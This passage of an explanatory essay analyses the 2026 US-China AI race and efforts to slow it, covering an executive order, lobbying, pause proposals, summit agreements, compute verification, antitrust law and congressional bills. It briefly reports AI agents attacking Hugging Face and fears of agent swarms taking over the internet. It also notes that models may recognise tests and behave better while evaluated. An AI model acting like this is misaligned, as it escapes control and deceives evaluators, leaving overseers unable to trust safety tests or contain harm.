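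The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg had also persuaded Trump not to sign. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk called this false, and that both he and Meta said the conversations took place after Trump had decided. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) gave the simpler explanation that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, China may have been only the reason he gave in public.

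The industry was also divided. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the order, and Kahn says that Anthropic did too. Republican voters seem to have agreed. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79% of them wanted the government to test models before release.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found it nearly identical to the May draft, except that the 90-day period had been cut to 30 days. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with shortening the period and keeping the scheme voluntary when some officials wanted it compulsory. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), kept the ban on using the order to create a licensing system.

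The objection to 90 days had some merit. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the best American models when it came out in July. If every American company had waited the full 90 days, the lead in *released* models could have almost disappeared. But the developer and the government would have had the new model during the wait, and researchers could have kept working. The country's real lead would therefore have shrunk much less than its lead in released models, and the time would have gone into fixing weaknesses that a foreign attacker could otherwise exploit.

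Sacks also had a point about voluntary arrangements, because a company can hardly refuse a request, such as the one to stagger GPT-5.6, from a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge that the order itself would have let officials pick winners, because officials would have helped choose which "trusted partners" saw a model early, using a secret test. They reply that officials already influence access through private negotiations, and that written rules would at least be easier to challenge.

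Race language, or the influence of the people using it, delayed the order by twelve days and cut the review period by two thirds, but did not defeat the order. The episode is good evidence that a few well-connected people can change AI policy by invoking China, but weaker evidence that the industry as a whole wanted them to.

### What the lobbying records leave out

American companies have to report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24.4 million, but that included lobbying on other issues, such as privacy and children's safety. All three companies spend far less on lobbying than on computers, which cost them billions of dollars.

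The forms are a poor measure of influence, however. They would not have recorded Sacks's telephone call. They also list topics and amounts but usually not which side a company took, so spending for safety testing looks the same as spending against it.

Election spending shows that the AI industry is divided over regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI and started with more than $100 million in commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic gave a smaller sum, $20 million, to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour safeguards.

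### Telling ambition from pressure

Replacing the people in charge or limiting what they own might slow the race if a desire for power drives it, but if competition forces everyone to hurry, new leaders would soon behave like the old ones. The two explanations lead to different predictions in at least four situations.

| Situation | If power drives the race | If the race forces everyone |
|---|---|---|
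| **A rule would bind every competitor equally** | Leading companies resist it | They welcome it |
| **Rivals provably slow down** | The others try to pull ahead | The others slow down too |
| **The gap with a rival changes** | Talk of a race stays the same | It rises and falls with the danger |
| **A founder is safe from investors** | He races anyway | He can afford more care |

Nobody has yet seen a clear case of either of the first two situations. The May order bound no one, and no close rival has proved that it has stopped.

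The way people talk about the race is some evidence for the first explanation. Trump said that the United States should avoid new rules because it was ahead, while OpenAI asked for lighter rules because China was determined to catch up. Zuckerberg was using China as an argument four years before ChatGPT. Because the argument leads to the same policy whoever is winning, the people making it are probably motivated more by the policy than by the race. This evidence only covers what people say, though, and companies that exaggerate a threat in Washington may still feel real pressure from each other.

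Vertesi and colleagues criticise executives, but they also explain that pressure well. They argue that a chief executive who needs outside money has little freedom, because the board and the finance chief direct the company towards a return on investment. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 support their argument, because the board had the formal power to change the company's direction but could not use it. The board, whose legal duty was to humanity and not to shareholders, dismissed Altman for not being candid with it. Almost all the staff, many of whom were about to sell shares, threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

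Meta is the best counterexample to the claim that investors drive the race. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so shareholders cannot remove him, yet Meta may spend $145 billion this year. His own ambition or his fear of losing to Google and OpenAI is a more likely explanation than investor pressure. China also provides some evidence against the claim, since its government depends much less on technology investors than Washington does. Abiri notes that in 2023 Chinese regulators dropped a proposed licensing requirement for generative AI, apparently to help Chinese companies compete, while keeping their controls on content. Something like the Regulation Sacrifice can therefore happen without pressure from Silicon Valley investors.

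The two explanations may also be hard to separate because competition selects for ambition. A cautious founder who declines to sign a 30-year lease may never raise enough money to run a frontier developer. Outsiders then see a field of ambitious people and conclude that ambition caused the race, when competition had already filtered out less ambitious founders. Board minutes and internal emails could help, especially if they showed whether executives are as worried about China in private as they say they are before Congress.

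## Attempts to slow the race by agreement

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and governments have tried to arrange a slowdown. Their attempts partly test the two explanations for the race, because a competitor racing out of fear should welcome a safe way to stop.

### Two open letters

In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No leading laboratory paused, and no government forced one to. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

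Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He is probably right about the models, but governments could have used a pause to work out how to inspect a data centre or to draft an exemption from competition law, both of which his proposal now needs.

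The institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence also made strong public support a condition for lifting the ban. The signatories included the AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, and political opponents such as Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading developers did not sign. The statement set no threshold and named no inspector, so even a company that agreed with it had no standard way to show its rivals that it was complying.

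### The September 2026 proposal

The next appeal came from employees of leading AI laboratories. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary, a milder request than asking it to slow AI down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

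On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown because AI was helping to build its successors, which had made progress much faster since the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

| Step | What would happen | Who has to agree |
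|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | Outside evaluators get lasting, employee-like access, check that the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents | Each company by itself |
| **Democratic coordination** | Companies in democratic countries adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | The companies, with legal help from governments |
| **Global coordination** | Democracies seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify it | Governments |

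Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes it less secretive but does not slow it down. Amodei also says pacing means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and to let outsiders confirm that this has been done, not halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Sam Altman asked the US government to help coordinate a slowdown and told Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. Musk also responded favourably. Favourable responses are easy to give, but one developer has stated its terms more exactly. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a market-leading company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier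 did so "in a verifiable manner". A company that wanted only to dominate would have little reason to say this, unless it was confident that nobody would ever meet the condition.

Meta's position is less clear. Its chief scientist signed the July statement, but a few weeks later Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to accelerate American innovation and slow rivals abroad. Amodei designed the second step for companies in democracies, so it excludes Chinese developers. Trump rejected the whole idea. He phoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience, "Whatever Dario said this weekend won't stop our progress."

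The political scientist Dave Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom but objected to letting him set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He is right that a limit on speed would suit a company in first place, which is a reason to have somebody else write the limit. It is a weaker reason to reject any limit, because one written by Congress could protect the public even if Anthropic also gained from it.

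### Whether a slowdown would freeze the American lead

China's foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering". China's state-run Global Times went further in an article that the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026). Experts in the article argue that the executives who want a slowdown and the officials who oppose one both want to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, says of the companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Musk's conduct in 2023 fits that description well.

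Amodei gives this interpretation some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", and he also wants tighter limits on chip sales to China. Forlini reports that Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, called the proposal an attempt to hold on to "a vanishing market lead".

A slowdown can preserve a lead or nearly erase it, depending on whether it limits the speed of progress or the level of capability. Suppose Chinese developers are three months behind. If both countries move at half speed, the Chinese need six months to reach the current American level, so the lead doubles in time while the gap in capability stays the same. If both countries instead agree to stop at a fixed level just above today's best American model, the Chinese almost catch up in about three months. A government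 that is behind should therefore prefer a capability ceiling to a speed limit, and one that is ahead should prefer the reverse.

If only the democracies slow down, China could overtake them. To gain one extra year, American companies would have to work at half speed for two years, making twelve months' worth of progress at the old pace. Chinese developers who carried on at full speed would make twenty-four months' worth and finish nine months ahead. To stay level, the United States would have to cut Chinese progress to about five eighths of its present speed. That is why Amodei pairs his slowdown with chip controls, and also why officials in Beijing can see the two as a single plan to contain China.

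This example assumes that Chinese developers learn nothing from American releases. If they learn a lot, an American slowdown would slow them too. Even so, the Global Times criticism is a good objection to Amodei's package, though not to every slowdown. China could test American intentions by proposing a ceiling, but so far it has not publicly done so.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

On 20 September, four days before Xi's meeting with Trump in Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries warn each other about serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent kept chip controls out of the discussion. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that by 24 September the two governments had held their first official talks on AI under Trump.

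The summit produced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's new name for all AI, although the term usually means only a far more capable kind. But China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which suggests that the two governments had not fully agreed on the term.

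Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that reports an escaped AI agent also admits a weakness to its rival, so without a clear threshold, officials will be tempted to decide that each incident is not serious enough to report.

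Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development.

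Bessent said the main result was an agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. He told CNBC that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement he described was a broader version of one from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

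The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as wanting more coordination on safety risks and AI that "always remains under human control", but does not mention a military agreement. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent described a separate session of the dialogue, although the two governments had scheduled one for November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a further agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither of the fuller accounts contains that phrase.

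Three days before the meeting, the United States had announced new restrictions on Chinese access to chips. The talks therefore show that rivals can cooperate on risks while still racing, which is useful if an accident happens. They provide little evidence of whether either country would slow down, because neither asked the other to. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Deciding what to limit

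Competitors who want to agree to slow down must first decide what to limit, and computing power is the easiest thing to measure. In November 2025 researchers at MIRI, which wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft treaty banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4. But better algorithms get more out of the same computers. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, within two years a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would previously have needed eight times as much computing power. MIRI would therefore also restrict some research on algorithms, which is far harder to police than computing power.

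Amodei's speed limit would apply to capabilities, especially AI's ability to improve itself. This targets the danger more directly, but developers would need a measure of capability that stayed fair from one year to the next, and tests go out of date quickly. A more workable compromise is to use computing power to decide which models inspectors examine, and then to limit what those models can do. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, similarly proposes that developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. However, such tests can miss dangers because models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would.

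### Checking chips and data centres

Inspectors could find the largest data centres from the air, as with missile silos. An Nvidia H100, with its share of servers and cooling, uses about 1.4 kilowatts. A data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, enough for a small city, and a government would struggle to hide the power lines. A thousand chips need only 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary warehouse.

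MIRI's draft would therefore require owners to register and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. This low threshold makes cheating harder. If each chip does useful work at about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 16 of them would take around five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cheat who wanted to finish in six months would need about ten such clusters working together, and a higher threshold would reduce that number.

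Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data and the settings.
3. Inspectors repeat short stretches of the run and check that the results match the fingerprints.
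4. Governments track chip sales so that nobody can assemble a large secret stock.

Inspectors could check a rule this way without taking the model away. But the scheme suits older training methods better than current ones, because in reinforcement learning a model spends much of its time generating attempts at a task, which looks much like answering customers. Each government would also have to believe that the other had not tampered with the chips. Tracking sales works best while most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the H200s it could legally buy because it was building its own chip industry, though he thought it was many years behind. If China catches up, tracking sales would require the two governments to share production records that both now treat as strategic secrets.

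Amodei's embedded evaluators could see things that a chip can't record, including plans, failed tests and arguments between staff. He compares them to the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. But bank supervisors work for the state, and a company that invites its own evaluators can influence who they are and what they publish. Beijing also seems unlikely to admit American evaluators to DeepSeek, or Washington to admit Chinese ones to Anthropic. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends giving authority over the most dangerous systems to a body that extends beyond any one coalition, with the United Nations involved. China would find such a body more acceptable than a club of democracies, but creating it would be slow, judging by the 13 years that governments spent discussing autonomous weapons before they agreed to start drafting rules.

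### Competition law between companies

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks what the practical difficulty is, given that four of the people apparently trapped in the race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk. One difficulty is that someone could sue them if they met and agreed to stop.

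American law prohibits agreements that restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their best products are restricting what customers can buy. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court answered that the engineers could not defend a restraint by claiming that competition was unreasonable. An AI company that defended an agreement to pause by citing the dangers of racing would be making a fairly similar argument. The Lawfare writer thinks that uncertainty about the law already discourages developers from working together on safety, and that a coordinated pause is the hardest case.

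*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of a pause, which carry different legal risks.

| Version | How the pause starts | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure persuades each developer | Lawful if each decides alone, but easy to ignore |
| **Agreement** | Developers promise each other to pause under set conditions | The greatest legal risk |
| **Shared auditor** | One auditor tests everyone's models, and all pause if any fails | Still an agreement between competitors |
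| **Legal duty** | The law requires tests, and a pause if they reveal dangerous capabilities | Little legal risk, but Congress has to act |

Companies could also slow down without an agreement. American law generally lets a company match what its rivals do, as long as they have not arranged it. If embedded evaluators published how fast each developer was moving, the others could see when one company slowed down and follow, much as the two firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But regulators could treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of a secret agreement.

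The cleanest solution is for Congress to exempt safety pauses from antitrust law, perhaps with an official at the talks. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies some protection for voluntary agreements with the government for national defence. Companies allowed to discuss delaying a model might also discuss what to charge for it, so an exemption should cover only specified safety measures and expire after a fixed time.

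### Newcomers

An agreement among today's leading companies to slow down can let a competitor just behind them take the lead. The developer of the best open-weight model is now about three months behind. If the leaders stopped for six months and that developer kept its pace, it would finish about three months ahead.

Legislators can avoid this by applying the same rule to any developer that crosses a threshold. Small companies could then carry on freely until they reached the dangerous level. But models keep getting cheaper to train and run, so more organisations can cross the threshold every year, and inspectors used to watching five companies might soon have to watch fifty. No one can enforce a pause on people who already have an open-weight model on their computers, either.

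Strict entry rules would make monitoring easier but would also protect the companies already at the frontier, as critics of the July statement complained. Legislators could limit that effect by charging small developers little or nothing for tests and making the largest companies pay for them. Even then, new companies would have to find the lawyers and testing staff that established ones already have.

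### The fear of being cheated

Amodei told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down. An agreement only needs to reveal cheating before the cheater gains too much, not make it impossible.

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, A and B each get 3 if both take care, 1 if both hurry, and 4 for hurrying alone. Suppose they play it every three months, and after each round the race continues with probability *d*. If B discovers A's cheating after *k* rounds, both then hurry for good. Cheating is worth (4 − 3*dᵏ*)/(1 − *d*) to A, and keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *d*). So A should keep it as long as

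*dᵏ* ≥ 1/3

If B would discover the cheating within three months, the agreement holds when the race has at least a 33% chance of lasting another round. That minimum rises to 58% if discovery would take six months, and to 76% if it would take a year. Slow inspections can therefore work in an open-ended race but fail in one that both sides expect to end soon. If recursive self-improvement arrives in 2027, as some people expect, an inspector who finds a secret project after a year will be too late.

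Conditional offers to pause help because no company has to stop alone, but they can also leave every company waiting. If Anthropic and OpenAI each sincerely promised to pause once the other had paused, neither would ever begin. A neutral body could avoid this by collecting signed promises that all take effect on the same day, once every major developer has signed. But any one developer could then block the agreement by refusing to sign, and a latecomer could demand special terms. Starting with a short pause would make it less risky for the companies to trust each other. If they all stopped large training runs for two weeks, a company that cheated could gain little, and evaluators could find out whether their methods worked.

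### Bills in Congress

A law would avoid some of these difficulties because American companies would not have to trust one another or negotiate a private agreement. As of early December 2026, none of the proposals to slow AI development had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer on 4 December, describes the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act as two of three major plans for regulating frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, although the third, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the much stricter Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September.

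| Proposal | Main limit | Likely effect at home | Likely effect abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff)** | The government must approve an advanced model before its release | Rushing a release gains less, but companies can still race to build internal models | Foreign models could catch up with released American ones during reviews |
| **SAFE AI Act (discussion draft)** | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Competitors face the same limit, so a careful one loses less | The real American lead could shrink unless China also slows |
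| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | A ban on superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced development | Lawful American companies could no longer race for that prize | Foreign developers could continue unless their governments agreed to stop |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants. It would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people. Developers would then have to pay for more of the harm caused by their own haste, which is the correction implied by Askell and colleagues' argument. But most of the measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress had passed the act on the day Transformer described it, they would not have begun until June 2028.

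Sanders and Casar would act sooner and more broadly. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that their bill would cover systems already in use. If so, it would remove products that people rely on as well as stop a race to superintelligence, and far more companies would have reason to fight it. Casar has since named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address the fear of a sudden, permanent lead much more directly, though regulators would have to decide when ordinary programming help from an AI becomes self-improvement.

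In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts five: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a wider pacing of the frontier. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees about state laws and liability but thinks Anthropic's own safety standards are still "woefully inadequate". He also complains that a company trying to set a good example at the frontier encourages others to race there too.

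Amodei's support for such a law is some evidence that competition constrains him, because an executive who cared only about winning would have less reason to ask for a limit on his own company. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic backed a specific bill that would cost it money and kept backing it through the amendments. His position also clearly benefits Anthropic, since he supports three bills on chips that would mainly restrain China.

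A binding limit is unlikely soon because Trump opposes it. The Republicans lost ground in November's midterm elections, but Trump can still veto a bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. Stricter chip controls could pass more easily, as part of the annual defence bill. If Congress tightens those controls without limiting American developers, it will slow China while the American companies keep racing one another, much as the Global Times experts predicted.
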